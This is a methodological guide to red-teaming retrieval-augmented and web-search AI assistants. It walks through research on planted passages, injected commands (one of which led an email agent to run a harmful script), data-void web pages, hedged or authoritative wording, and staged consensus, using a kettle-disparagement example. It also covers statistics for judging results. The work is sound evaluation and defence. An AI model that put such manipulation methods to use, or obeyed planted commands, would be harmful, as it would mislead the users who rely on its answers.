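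The attack tended to succeed where honest documents matched the question less closely, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured how similar the fifth-best honest document was to the question. In the MS MARCO collection of web passages, the similarity was about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. Before planting anything, a tester can make the same measurement on a company's own documents to find the questions they cover poorly.

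Placing the text by hand may also understate the danger. In one test, GPT-4o-mini worked as an email agent, and the planted text contained a command to run a harmful script. The attack succeeded 4 percent of the time when the testers placed the text in the context themselves, and 26 percent when the text had the tuned prefix and the agent retrieved it. The prefix changed the text as well as its ranking, which may explain the difference. Either way, a tester can't treat the hand-placed figure as an upper limit.

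For text without instructions, the zero is misleading in another way, because a false claim about kettles already matches the topic of a question about kettles. Yang and colleagues planted five false passages for each of 500 questions and, in their simplest attack, did nothing to make the passages more likely to be retrieved. Their retrieval scores imply that 29 percent of those passages reached the model on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The implied figure was 13 percent on MS MARCO and 77 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia article.

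### What a reranker filters out

Many retrieval systems have a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. In Yang and colleagues' test, the retriever fetched 100 candidates and a small reranker called MiniLM chose the best five. They had trained the reranker only on honest documents. They also appended the question to every candidate so that a planted passage would gain nothing by repeating it. Llama3-8B wrote the answers.

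| Planted text | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to give the attacker's answer | 67.2% → 2.4% | 74.6% → 4.8% | 89.0% → 10.4% |
| Plain false text | 37.0% → 27.6% | 13.8% → 25.2% | 58.2% → 34.4% |
| False text written to suit a reranker | 91.8% → 63.0% | 80.2% → 40.6% | 88.6% → 73.2% |

*Attack success rate without a reranker → with one.*

The reranker almost eliminated the commands but did much less against plain false text, whose success rate nearly doubled on MS MARCO. This is probably because a reranker selects passages that answer the question, and a false passage does answer it. Yang and colleagues describe rerankers as a "free lunch" against existing attacks, which is fair for commands but not for false claims. A test that uses only commands will therefore greatly overestimate how well a reranker protects against manipulation that contains no instructions.

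The kind of reranker matters as well. Yin and colleagues used a general language model, Qwen3-8B, to both rerank the candidates and write the answer, and tested seven attacks that earlier researchers had designed to promote products. With the candidates held fixed, adding this reranker *raised* the attacks' success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points, because the planted text could influence the reranker too. Passing on only its top five choices reduced that increase by 4.6 points.

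Retrieval also changed which attack looked most dangerous. When placement was guaranteed, the strongest attack was a plain instruction to override the model's task, which moved a document from tenth place to about fourth on average. Once Yin and colleagues re-indexed the altered documents, those with this instruction stayed among the top ten candidates only 59 percent of the time, because the unrelated text made the description a worse match for the query. Documents with text that another language model had refined over repeated attempts stayed in the top ten 87 to 98.5 percent of the time. Tests that guarantee placement may therefore rank attacks in the wrong order and lead defenders to prepare for the wrong one.

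Both papers tested models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the influence part of their figures is weak evidence about current frontier models. The retrieval part doesn't depend on the size of the model that writes the answer.

### Testing on the live web

Testing everything a commercial search assistant does requires publishing a web page and then asking the assistant about its topic. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues did this for 56 invented topics in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). A data void is a subject on which the web has little or no reliable content, such as a made-up term or an odd claim about a recent trade fair. One of their pages explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red.

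For each topic, ChatGPT wrote a single page of 700 to 1,000 words, which two of the researchers checked. Each page contained a few invented names or phrases as markers, so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer that didn't cite it. They put 20 pages on a long-established site, 21 on new sites that they reported to Google, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. After 25 days, when the answers had become fairly stable from one day to the next, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers.

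The planted page showed up in 31 percent of the answers. Nearly all of these answers cited it, while a few used its content without a citation or only listed the link. None of the 135 answers about the undiscovered pages used them, compared with 42.3 percent of the answers in the other two groups combined. The models probably never saw the undiscovered pages, so this result can't show how persuasive those pages were.

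The user's tone had little effect on whether the planted pages appeared in answers, but it did affect whether the answers warned about them. The pages appeared in 28 percent of answers to sceptical questions, 31 percent for neutral ones and 34 percent for excited ones, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, 40 (26.8 percent) hedged or warned about it. The share was 41 percent when the user sounded sceptical and 16 percent when the user was neutral.

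Averaging over their mix of pages, Guerra and colleagues also found no significant difference between the models, and their tests rule out a doubling or halving of the odds. But the results varied by kind of site. On the established site, Gemini picked up the planted page in 78 percent of answers and ChatGPT in 38 percent. On the new sites reported to Google, Gemini did so in 14 percent and ChatGPT in 43 percent. A tester who looks only at the average could miss these opposite differences.

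These success rates measure how often the planted page appeared in an answer, whether or not the answer endorsed it. An answer that cited the page about red aircraft but called it unverified still counted as a success. The topics were also chosen so that almost nothing on the web would contradict the planted page, whereas a planted page about kettles would have to compete with real reviews.

The number of topics limits what such a test can show. After allowing for the factors they had varied, Guerra and colleagues attributed about 37 percent of the remaining variation to differences between topics. Asking about the same 56 topics many more times would have told them little about other topics. With a fixed budget, a tester usually learns more by adding questions than by repeating the same ones.

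A second live test, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), covers ten invented topics, each with three public posts, and ten AI search platforms. Nine topics succeeded, but each had 210 chances over seven days, so this rate per topic can't be compared with the 31 percent above, which is a rate per answer. The tenth topic produced no citation or marker in any of its 210 chances, apparently because the platforms misread its name. DeepSeek didn't cite posts on any of the ten topics.

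Style can also affect the two stages differently. In a separate analysis of ordinary web pages, Guerra and colleagues used ChatGPT's search logs to identify which pages it retrieved and which of those it cited. Pages with an authoritative tone were about as likely as others to be retrieved, but their odds of being cited were a quarter lower. The pages differed in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that tone caused the difference. It is still a reason to record retrieval and citation separately, and not to assume that a commanding tone always helps.

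A live test also puts false statements where strangers can find them. Guerra and colleagues used harmless made-up claims, avoided real people and medical advice, and took the pages down afterwards. For a test about real products or medicine, stored results are safer.

### What to compare the answer with

A system sometimes gives the attacker's answer even when no planted passage has reached the model. In Yang and colleagues' tests with the reranker in place, commands "succeeded" on 12 of the 500 Natural Questions items (2.4 percent). But the commands' retrieval score implies that only about two of the 2,500 planted passages reached the model. At least ten of the 12 successes must have had another cause, such as the model's own mistakes or a loose match between the answer and the attacker's wording.

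The remedy is a clean baseline, in which the system answers the same questions with nothing planted. Chang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the poisoned system gives the attacker's answer and the clean one does not. Baselines also expose faulty scoring. Chen and colleagues checked their 572 clean runs and found that the judge model had wrongly marked one answer about vitamin D as recommending the attacker's product, which they corrected by hand.

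Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, keep matched clean and poisoned answers for every question, including those where the system retrieved no planted passage. To test whether an answer depended on the planted text, they delete the planted passages, leave the others in the same order without fetching replacements, and ask again. If the attacker's answer disappears, the planted text was necessary for it.

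They also look for planted text that works only in combination with an honest source. Suppose a planted page says that any kettle slower than 2 minutes 45 has an obsolete heating element, but doesn't mention the Birch. An honest review gives the Birch's time as 2 minutes 50, and the model wrongly concludes that its heating element is obsolete. Removing either page would break the attack, so a tester needs to run the question without the planted page, without the honest one, and without both.

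A clean baseline can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of adding any page. An extra page takes up space, may push an honest one out of the results, and mentions the Alder once more. The tester therefore also needs a neutral control edit, a page with the same length, subject and position but without the feature under test. Suppose the assistant recommends the Birch in 90 percent of clean runs, 82 percent with the neutral page and 60 percent with the slanted one. Then 8 points of the fall come from adding a page and 22 from the slant. If the slant also affects ranking, the tester should first compare the two pages in the same fixed position, then repeat the comparison with the system doing its own retrieval.

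### Runs that should not count as resistance

A run in which a search agent never reads the planted page is not evidence of resistance, just as the runs in which Rashidi's agent called no tool were not. The page may be missing from the results, or the agent may see the link and not open it. Agents often don't use the results they receive. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents on live platforms cited between 1.7 and 34 percent of them, depending on the platform.

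Suppose that in 100 runs the planted page is missing from the results 40 times, appears but is not opened 25 times, and is opened 35 times. Of the 35 runs that opened it, 14 end in the attacker's answer. The attack's success rate is then 14 percent overall and 40 percent among runs that opened the page. The model read the page and resisted it in only 21 runs, not in all 86 that ended without the attacker's answer. The 25 unopened cases should be examined separately because the agent still saw the title and snippet, which may be enough to convey the claim.

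Abstentions cause a similar problem. Suppose the assistant recommends the Birch in 80 of 100 clean runs and the Alder in 15, and declines to choose in 5. With the hedged page planted, it recommends the Birch in 50 and the Alder in 15, and declines in 35. The attack success rate for "recommend the Alder" hasn't changed, yet the Birch has lost 30 recommendations. Whether the attack succeeded depends on the attacker's aim, so the tester should report correct answers, attacker's answers, other wrong answers and abstentions separately.

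Recording how each answer changed is even more informative. On Natural Questions without a reranker, plain false text produced the attacker's answer for 37.0 percent of questions, but the share of correct answers fell only from 33.4 to 23.2 percent. Most of the attacker's successes were therefore probably on questions the system already got wrong. Replacing one wrong answer with another can still serve an attacker, but the harm is different from that of replacing a correct answer.

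The scoring rule can change the result as much as the attack does. Many tests, including those of Yang and colleagues, count an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's wording. Dahal and Xiong planted one passage per question, used no defence, and scored the same 100 answers from Llama-3-8B in two ways. The attacker's wording appeared in 60 answers, but a judge model (GPT-4o-mini) labelled only 35 as endorsing it and 9 more as uncertain. Searching for the wording would count "one source claims the Alder boils in 2 minutes 30, but no test supports this" as a successful attack because it contains the false figure, even though it is a good answer.

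Answers can also contain the attacker's wording when the system is clean, with no planted text. On the same set of questions, adding a cautionary instruction to the clean system reduced the number of answers with that wording by 13 in 100, so at least 13 in 100 must have contained it without the instruction.

### Answers that move without flipping

Even a careful count of endorsements misses an answer that changes from "buy the Birch" to "it's close". Chen and colleagues measured such changes by having a judge model score every answer from 0 to 1, according to how far it had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's claim. They then subtracted the score of the tested model's clean answer to the same question.

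The subtraction matters because the clean answers averaged 0.106, not zero, and 38 of the 572 scored 0.5 or more. Most of those were about health, where the reference answers were more cautious than current clinical guidelines. Without the subtraction, the test would have counted existing differences between the model's answers and the reference answers as effects of the attack.

The attack that combined a forged authority with a citation chain won the recommendation in 213 cases (37 percent) and failed in 359. In 54 of the failures (15.0 percent), the answer still moved at least 0.3 towards the attacker's claim, which is slightly more than one step on the judge's five-point scale. The attack therefore either won the recommendation or moved the answer that far in 47 percent of cases.

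Some of this movement is noise, because both the agent and the judge can vary between runs. Hidden commands almost never succeeded, so they give a rough estimate of that noise. The answer moved by 0.3 or more in only 2.5 percent of their failures, and on average it moved slightly away from the attacker's claim. The rate was 9.6 percent for a single forged authority and 8.8 percent for synthetic consensus. All three attacks that relied on apparent credibility were therefore well above the noise level.

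The same comparison helps to interpret results for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, but 8 of its 264 answers (3.0 percent) moved by at least 0.3. That is very close to the rate for hidden commands, so it is weak evidence of any real influence. Chen and colleagues ran each clean question only once per model, so they couldn't measure the noise directly. A tester can measure it by running each clean question twice and scoring the second answer against the first.

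## Testing the effect of tone and hedging in a single document

A neutral control page separates the effect of a slant from the effect of adding a page. It can't isolate which part of the slant caused the effect, because a slanted page may differ from a neutral one in facts and emphasis as well as tone. To isolate tone, a tester needs a minimal pair, two texts that make the same claim and differ only in the wording under test. One version of a kettle page might say that tests *show* the Birch boils a litre in 2 minutes 50 seconds, and the other that tests *suggest* it. If the assistant recommends the Birch less often after reading the second version, the hedge is the likely cause.

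### Building a minimal pair

Rewriting a whole page in a new tone usually changes more than the tone. A language model told to make a page sound authoritative may add a statistic, drop a caveat or move the main claim to the first line, and any of these could change the answer. Swapping single words is safer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of tone in models' explanations of their reasoning, made hedged, neutral and confident versions of each text by swapping words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", and checked that the swaps hadn't changed the length.

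The neutral version is worth the extra work because a tester who finds a difference between only a hedged and a confident version can't tell whether the hedge weakened the claim or the booster strengthened it.

Hedging is sometimes justified, so both versions should also state the evidence, for example "in 20 timed runs". The model then has the same grounds for belief in each case, and a large difference between its answers is harder to defend. Testers also need pairs about false claims, because a model that discounts every hedged claim will make more mistakes on true claims and fewer on false ones.

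The tester presents both versions of the planted page with the same question and the same honest pages, and in the same position among those pages. That position can vary at random from one question to the next. The tester runs the two versions in separate conversations and in random order, so that an update to the service halfway through doesn't affect only one of them.

### Comparing the outcomes with McNemar's test

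Suppose a tester builds 100 pairs, each about a different product. The assistant recommends the product 70 times after reading the confident version and 60 times after reading the hedged one. Sorting the questions by both outcomes gives this table:

| | Recommended after the hedged version | Not recommended after the hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended after the confident version** | 56 | 14 |
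| **Not recommended after the confident version** | 4 | 26 |

On 82 of the questions the wording made no difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 18. If tone had no effect, each of those 18 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. With b for the 14 and c for the 4, the test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (14 − 4)² / 18 = 5.56

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.018. When b + c is below about 25, the exact version of the test is more reliable. It adds up the probabilities of all the coin-toss results at least as uneven as the one observed:

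p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If b and c are equal, p is 1. The 14–4 split gives p = 0.031, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same totals of 70 and 60 could have come from 30 questions that went one way and 20 that went the other. Then χ² would be 100 / 50 = 2, the exact p-value would be 0.20, and the ten-point gap could easily be luck. A report that gives only the two percentages therefore leaves out the numbers that matter most, b and c.

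The test also assumes that each pair is independent evidence. Running 15 claims on five models gives 75 pairs of answers, but if one claim is oddly worded, it may mislead all five models. It is better to run the test separately for each model.

### Which web passages win an argument

Research on this question largely starts with Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which the web disagrees, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected real passages for each side through Google. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and had to answer using only those two passages. The final dataset for LLaMA-2 Chat, one of the models tested, held 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

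They measured how convincing a passage was by its win-rate, the share of these contests in which the model gave the passage's answer. For a passage p_yes that supports "yes" on question q:

WR(p_yes, q) = average of 1[f(p_yes, p, q) = yes] over the opposing passages p

The function f returns the model's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A passage that wins 7 of its 10 contests has a win-rate of 0.7. Wan and colleagues ran every contest with the passages in both orders, because order can bias the answer, and kept only passages that faced at least five opponents.

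They then edited the "yes" passages, mostly with Claude Instant v1, and measured the change in win-rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage, which should affect neither its style nor its relevance. Compared with that control, adding scientific references or making the text more confident, technical or objective left the win-rate about the same or lowered it. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised its win-rate substantially, even when they changed only one sentence.

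This suggests that the signs people use to judge credibility had little effect on the models, which also included GPT-4 and two small open models. But one of the relevance edits also added a sentence that made the passage's answer to the question obvious, which gave the models a new, clear claim to copy.

The style edits weren't minimal pairs either. In a printed example, the "objective" rewrite cut a passage about landline phones from nearly 100 words to about 55 and dropped its advice to use a landline to verify strange requests. If a rewrite like that loses a contest, the missing content may be the reason. The experiment is good evidence that asking a model to restyle a page is a poor way to make it more convincing, but weaker evidence about the effect of a single hedge or booster.

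Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate the credibility of single passages from one to five. The ratings had little correlation with the win-rates, so a tester can't replace the experiment by asking the model how convincing each page is.

### Visibility in the answer

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, measured how much of an answer draws on a page. Their title stands for generative engine optimisation, and they wrote for website owners. Their simplest measure of visibility is a share of words:

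visibility = words in the sentences that cite the source / words in the whole answer

If a sentence cites several sources, each gets an equal share of its words. A second measure gives less weight to sentences later in the answer.

Visibility is different from belief. If an assistant spends half its answer explaining why the Alder's page is wrong, that page scores 50 percent.

Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, after another model had rewritten one of them in one of nine ways. On the position-weighted measure, an unedited page scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, adding statistics to 25.2, and adding citations to 24.6, while a more persuasive and authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3. They conclude that tone made no significant difference, although they list it among the "high-performing" methods in their main table. On a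 subjective score assigned by GPT-3.5, the page with the changed tone scored 22.9, against 19.3 for the unedited page.

The three strongest edits all add material. In one example, the rewritten page includes a figure for the growth in robot use that the original passage didn't contain. A gain from such an edit doesn't show the effect of tone, because the model had more to quote.

A larger test two years later found almost no benefit from these methods. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) applied them to about 1,900 queries in six areas, including shopping, news and debates, and measured how much earlier the answer cited the edited page. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and area showed a significant gain. None of the three was a change of tone alone, and none was in question answering. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain.

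For retail products, an authoritative rewrite of a page moved its citation up by an average of 0.11 places with GPT-4o mini and down by 0.53 with Haiku. Putting the page first in the model's context moved the citation up by 2.77 and 1.61 places, respectively. A tester who lets the position in the context vary between the two versions of a page could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of tone.

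Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it earlier, and this is probably part of the reason. Their claim that the position-weighted scores in *GEO* support their findings is harder to accept, because quotations raised that score from 19.3 to 27.2. The studies also used different models and different numbers of competing pages. They mostly agree on tone, however, as neither found that an authoritative voice helped much.

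*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of this research, reports a similar result from a study of online shopping, in which 10 of 15 rules of thumb for rewriting had a neutral or negative effect. Systematically optimised rewrites did better, so an attacker who tries many versions of a page and keeps the best may succeed where a fixed rule such as "sound authoritative" fails.

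### News style, academic style and rumour

*GEO* and *C-SEO Bench* measured prominence, while *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) measured whether planted text leads agents to wrong conclusions. Its test system, POTEMKIN, sits between an agent and its search tool and replaces some of the results. The agent had to judge a balanced sample of 150 true and false claims from AVeriTeC, a public set of real claims with fact-checkers' verdicts.

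Their main measure is the drift rate, the share of the agent's verdicts that are wrong:

drift rate = wrong verdicts / (all runs − abstentions)

Leaving abstentions out of the drift rate avoids penalising an agent for admitting uncertainty, but it can also make the rate misleading. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 100 claims right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its drift rate is 30 / 80, or 37.5 percent. If hedged text then makes it abstain on 20 of the claims it used to get right, the rate rises to 50 percent, even though it gets no more claims wrong. If it instead abstains on 20 that it used to get wrong, the rate falls to about 17 percent. This is another reason to report abstentions separately.

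Zhan and colleagues first varied the number of planted passages among the ten that the agent retrieved. With none, 7.9 percent of verdicts were wrong. The drift rate was 40.2 percent with one planted passage, 55.8 percent with three and 57.9 percent with five. They conclude that the effect levels off early, which is true of three of the five agents. DeepSeek-V3 kept getting worse (34.7, 50.7 and 66.2 percent), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with five planted passages than with three. Adding planted passages also increases both the amount of false text and the apparent agreement among sources, so separating their effects needs another test.

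They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the planted text in three styles: a neutral one modelled on news-agency reports, a formal academic one with citations and statistics, and an informal, hedged one like a rumour.

| Agent | News | Academic | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 46.7% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.7% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 51.3% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
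| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.7% | 44.0% | 36.7% |
| **Overall** | **54.8%** | **42.4%** | **36.9%** |

*Drift rate by style of the planted text.*

News style misled every agent most, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models resistant to openly persuasive text but not to neutral-sounding facts. They didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that the three versions were freely rewritten, so they may also differ in length, detail and how directly they address the claim. A news report tends to state its main point at once, while an academic paragraph may surround it with references. Gemini also wrote the texts for all five agents, so any quirk in how it writes academic prose would have affected all of them.

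The news style also appealed to authority. One sample passage, about abortion law in New Zealand, says that "legal reviews confirm" its reading of the law. The comparison therefore shows that a plain-looking passage can mislead more than a scholarly-looking one, but not which feature of the passage is responsible.

All five agents are now old. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the work on models from 2026, using five of the ten planted passages and 100 scenarios per model. The drift rate was 26.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.1 for GPT-5.2, 46.5 for Qwen3.5, 48.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 52.4 for DeepSeek V3.2. The average was 42.5 percent, which is lower than the older group's 58.4 but still high. They didn't repeat the style or hedging tests, so this work doesn't show whether newer models are still most vulnerable to news style.

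POTEMKIN also tests navigation, using fake papers that cite one another in loops and waste the agent's searches. Resistance to false text didn't predict resistance to these traps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate of the newer models but still entered 58 percent of the traps. An agent that does well on the tests of wording should therefore still be tested on how it follows links.

### Whether hedging makes agents reject true claims

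In their most striking result, which they call the "punishment of honesty", Zhan and colleagues found that agents wrongly rejected 14.5 percent of true claims when the wording was hedged and 6.8 percent when it was confident. On false claims, the error rates were 43.1 percent for hedged versions and 45.7 percent for confident ones. This experiment used minimal pairs, in which the two versions of a claim differed only in markers such as "results suggest" and "results prove". Their lengths were within 5 percent of each other, and the agents had the same instructions.

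An attacker could use such an effect to suppress a true claim just by hedging it, as the page about the Birch does. But the percentages come from very few claims. Llama-3's error rate on hedged true claims is 26.7 percent, or 4 out of 15, and its rate on confident ones is 6.7 percent, or 1 out of 15. The paper doesn't print the counts, but working back from every agent's percentages in this way gives totals that match the overall figures exactly:

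| | Hedged version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| True claims judged wrongly | 10 of 69 | 5 of 73 |
| False claims judged wrongly | 31 of 72 | 32 of 70 |

Doubling all of these counts would give the same percentages, but every agent's count would then be even, which would be a strange coincidence.

The doubled error rate on true claims thus reflects a difference of five errors. Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3 each made four of the ten errors on hedged claims. GPT-4o made no errors on true claims in either version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made two in each, and Qwen's only error was on a confident claim.

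Zhan and colleagues say they applied McNemar's test, but they report neither a p-value nor how many pairs had an error only in the hedged version or only in the confident one. The agents' error totals still limit what the p-value could be. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, six occurred only with hedging and one only with confident wording, which gives p = 0.125. If none overlapped, the split was 10 to 5 and p = 0.30. The p-value could be below 0.05 only if Qwen's one error had no hedged run to pair with, which is possible because many of Qwen's runs failed. These calculations also treat the agents as independent, although they probably judged the same 15 or so claims.

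The result therefore justifies a larger test but is too weak to support a general statement about how agents treat honest uncertainty. If hedging caused errors on 10 percent of true claims and prevented them on 2 percent, a tester would need about 145 different true claims to have an 80 percent chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 for a single agent.

The finding of no difference on false claims is equally uncertain. Assuming the runs are independent, the 95 percent interval for the effect of hedging extends from about 19 points fewer errors to 14 points more. GPT-4o made more errors on the hedged versions and DeepSeek-V3 made fewer, so the average may combine opposite effects, or the differences may all be noise.

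*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, June 2026) found that hedging a false claim had a much larger effect. Five models read a note about an employee, Alice, and decided whether to grant requests for access to a system. Alice was only a viewer. When the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, each model wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests, the highest rate possible given the mix of requests. When the note said that she was "probably" one, the rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 24 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, and 40 percent for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B.

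The effect of a hedge also depended on its wording. A note that the claim was "recorded but never verified" nearly eliminated wrong decisions, while most models treated "reportedly" much like a flat statement. Testing only one hedge may therefore give an unrepresentative result.

The note was the only evidence about Alice's role. When Kwon also gave three of the models a reliable staff directory, they made no wrong grants. A search assistant usually has several pages to compare, so a hedge could affect it much less than it affected the models in this artificial task.

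### Labels around the text

The text around a passage can influence a model more than the passage itself. Many retrieval systems insert labels such as "Reference:" before each passage, and developers may think of these as mere formatting. In June 2026, Zhu, Li and Liu tested such labels in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*. For each of 500 multiple-choice questions, they picked one wrong option and placed a sentence before the question stating that this option was the answer. They varied only the label on that sentence.

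Without the planted sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4 percent of the questions correctly. With it, the model gave the planted wrong answer on 72.4 percent of questions when the sentence had no label, 80.2 percent when it was labeled "Reference:", 95.6 percent when it was labeled "Instruction:" and 11.4 percent when it was labeled "Example:".

GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer under "Reference:" but not under "Example:" on 345 questions, and the reverse happened on one question. With an effect this large, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰².

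"Example:" also had the lowest rate on the other three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B). The difference comes mostly from "Example:" suppressing the content. On GPT-5.5, "Reference:" raised the rate about 8 points above the rate without a label, while "Example:" lowered it by 61. On Llama-3-8B, the made-up label "Zorple:" produced the planted answer on 88.4 percent of questions, more than "Instruction:" did. A meaningless word probably doesn't add authority, so a high rate under a label doesn't prove that the model treats the label as a sign of a good source. An example, by contrast, usually illustrates something, so a model has good reason not to treat it as the answer to the question.

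The effect was much smaller in text that looked more like a retrieved passage. When Zhu and colleagues put the wrong answer in a short background paragraph, GPT-5.5 gave that answer on 39.4 percent of questions when the paragraph was labeled "Reference:" and 23.2 percent when it was labeled "Example:", a gap of 16 points. In arithmetic problems, where the model could work out the answer itself, a misleading earlier solution had no effect on GPT-5.5.

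In most systems the developer, not an attacker, chooses these labels. They still affect any test of tone. If a label makes the model accept almost everything, confident wording can add little, and if a label suppresses the content, it can hide the effect of a hedge. A tester should use the same labels as the real system and publish them with the results.

### Why the findings on style differ

The results look contradictory. Confident and scholarly wording had little or no effect in the experiments by Wan and colleagues and by Puerto and colleagues. But the average drift rate in POTEMKIN was 18 points higher for news style than for rumour, and a single hedging word reversed many decisions in Kwon's test.

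Much of the conflict disappears if weakening a claim and strengthening it are separate effects. Most web pages already state their claims flatly, so adding confidence changes little, while hedging removes confidence the model was relying on. This fits the weak results for authoritative rewrites, the low drift rate for rumours, and the large effects of "probably" and "Example:". It also explains why academic style did no better than plain news style. If this explanation is right, an attacker would gain more by casting doubt on a rival than by sounding like an expert.

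One result doesn't fit so well. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-70B write false passages in six styles and tested them on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Passages in the style of an encyclopaedia or a scientific reference misled the models most when a question needed only one fact, while news reports and confident language misled them most when it required combining facts. The most misleading style may therefore depend on the question, which could help explain why news style did so well in POTEMKIN, where checking a claim often takes more than one step. But the paper's chart rescales the scores to make the styles easier to compare, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

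The amount of competing evidence is another likely cause. Peng and colleagues used questions that the models could answer correctly from memory. In a separate test of three kinds of falsehood, every model kept its correct answer less than 20 percent of the time after reading a single false passage. The models did notably better when they also had a correct passage to compare. Style can make little difference when one false passage misleads the model almost every time, or when a reliable source settles the question. It probably matters most when the passages disagree and none is clearly better.

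Some of the apparent effect of tone may come from directness. Wan and colleagues found that passages gained most from addressing the question closely, and news style may do that better than academic style. A tester can check this by writing each false claim in both styles, with the claim in the first sentence of one version and the last sentence of another. If news style loses its advantage when the claim is in the same place in both styles, the advantage came from the claim's position.

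None of these experiments exactly covers the hedged kettle page, because its hedge would have to reduce the model's confidence in a claim that other pages state without doubt. A tester could check for this effect by leaving the honest pages unchanged, switching the planted page between its hedged and flat versions, and counting how often the Birch loses a recommendation or the assistant declines to choose.

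## Testing the effect of claimed authority and apparent consensus

Even a plainly worded claim looks stronger when other people seem to support it. Suppose the maker of the Alder kettle wants the assistant to warn shoppers, falsely, that the Birch's switch often fails within a year. The maker can plant that claim alone or with any of three kinds of invented support.

| Planted version | What the assistant reads |
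|---|---|
| Plain claim | An unknown reviewer's page about the failing switch |
| Claimed authority | The same page under the name of an invented appliance-testing institute |
| Asserted agreement | The unknown reviewer's page, with an added sentence that repair experts now agree about the fault |
| Staged agreement | Three pages about the fault, apparently by three unconnected reviewers |

Real attacks often combine these devices, but a tester should switch each one on and off separately, which gives eight versions. Staging agreement takes the attacker more effort than asserting it, because staging means getting three pages into the results and asserting takes one sentence. The devices also need different checks. Looking up the institute would expose the invented authority but would not reveal that three ordinary-looking reviews were staged.

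The effect of staged agreement is the hardest to isolate because three pages bring in more text and more arguments than one, and they push two additional honest pages out of the results. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separately counts publishers, distinct reports, the number of times a report appears, and evidence roots, which are the original sources that the reports rest on. If three shopping blogs each rewrite the same owner's complaint about the Birch, there are three publishers and three distinct reports, but only one evidence root.

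### When agreement is evidence

Suppose that, before anyone reads a review, there is a 10 percent chance that the Birch has a faulty switch. Suppose also that a reviewer is three times likelier to report the fault if it exists than if it doesn't. A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9, and by Bayes' rule each independent report multiplies the odds by three:

odds after n independent reports = (1 / 9) × 3ⁿ

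One report raises the probability to 25 percent, two to 50 percent, and three to 75 percent. Three copies of one report leave it at 25 percent. Once the first copy exists, the other two would appear whether or not the switch is faulty, so they multiply the odds by one.

The reports are independent if, given the true state of the switch, one reviewer's report doesn't make another's more likely. If the fault is real, honest reviewers will still tend to agree, because they are all observing the same fault. Two reviewers who each bought and tested a kettle come close to being independent, but two who read the same complaint or tested the same damaged sample don't.

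Partial copying also removes much of the value of additional reports. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would report the fault 60 percent of the time if it exists and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. The second and third reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of copying the first reviewer and otherwise work alone. After the first report, the chance that the second reviewer also reports the fault is 80 percent if it exists (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 60 percent if it doesn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The second report therefore multiplies the odds that the fault exists by only 80/60, or 1.33, and so does the third. Together the three reports raise the probability to 37 percent, about half the figure for independent reports.

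Planted reports should count for even less. The maker of the Alder would publish them whether or not the switch was faulty, so a reader who knew this would stay at 10 percent. An assistant usually doesn't know that reports are planted. If three pages look unconnected, it can reasonably become more confident after reading them. A system that ignored all agreement would do badly on honest reviews, so a test needs some cases in which the agreement is real.

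### One, two and three planted sources

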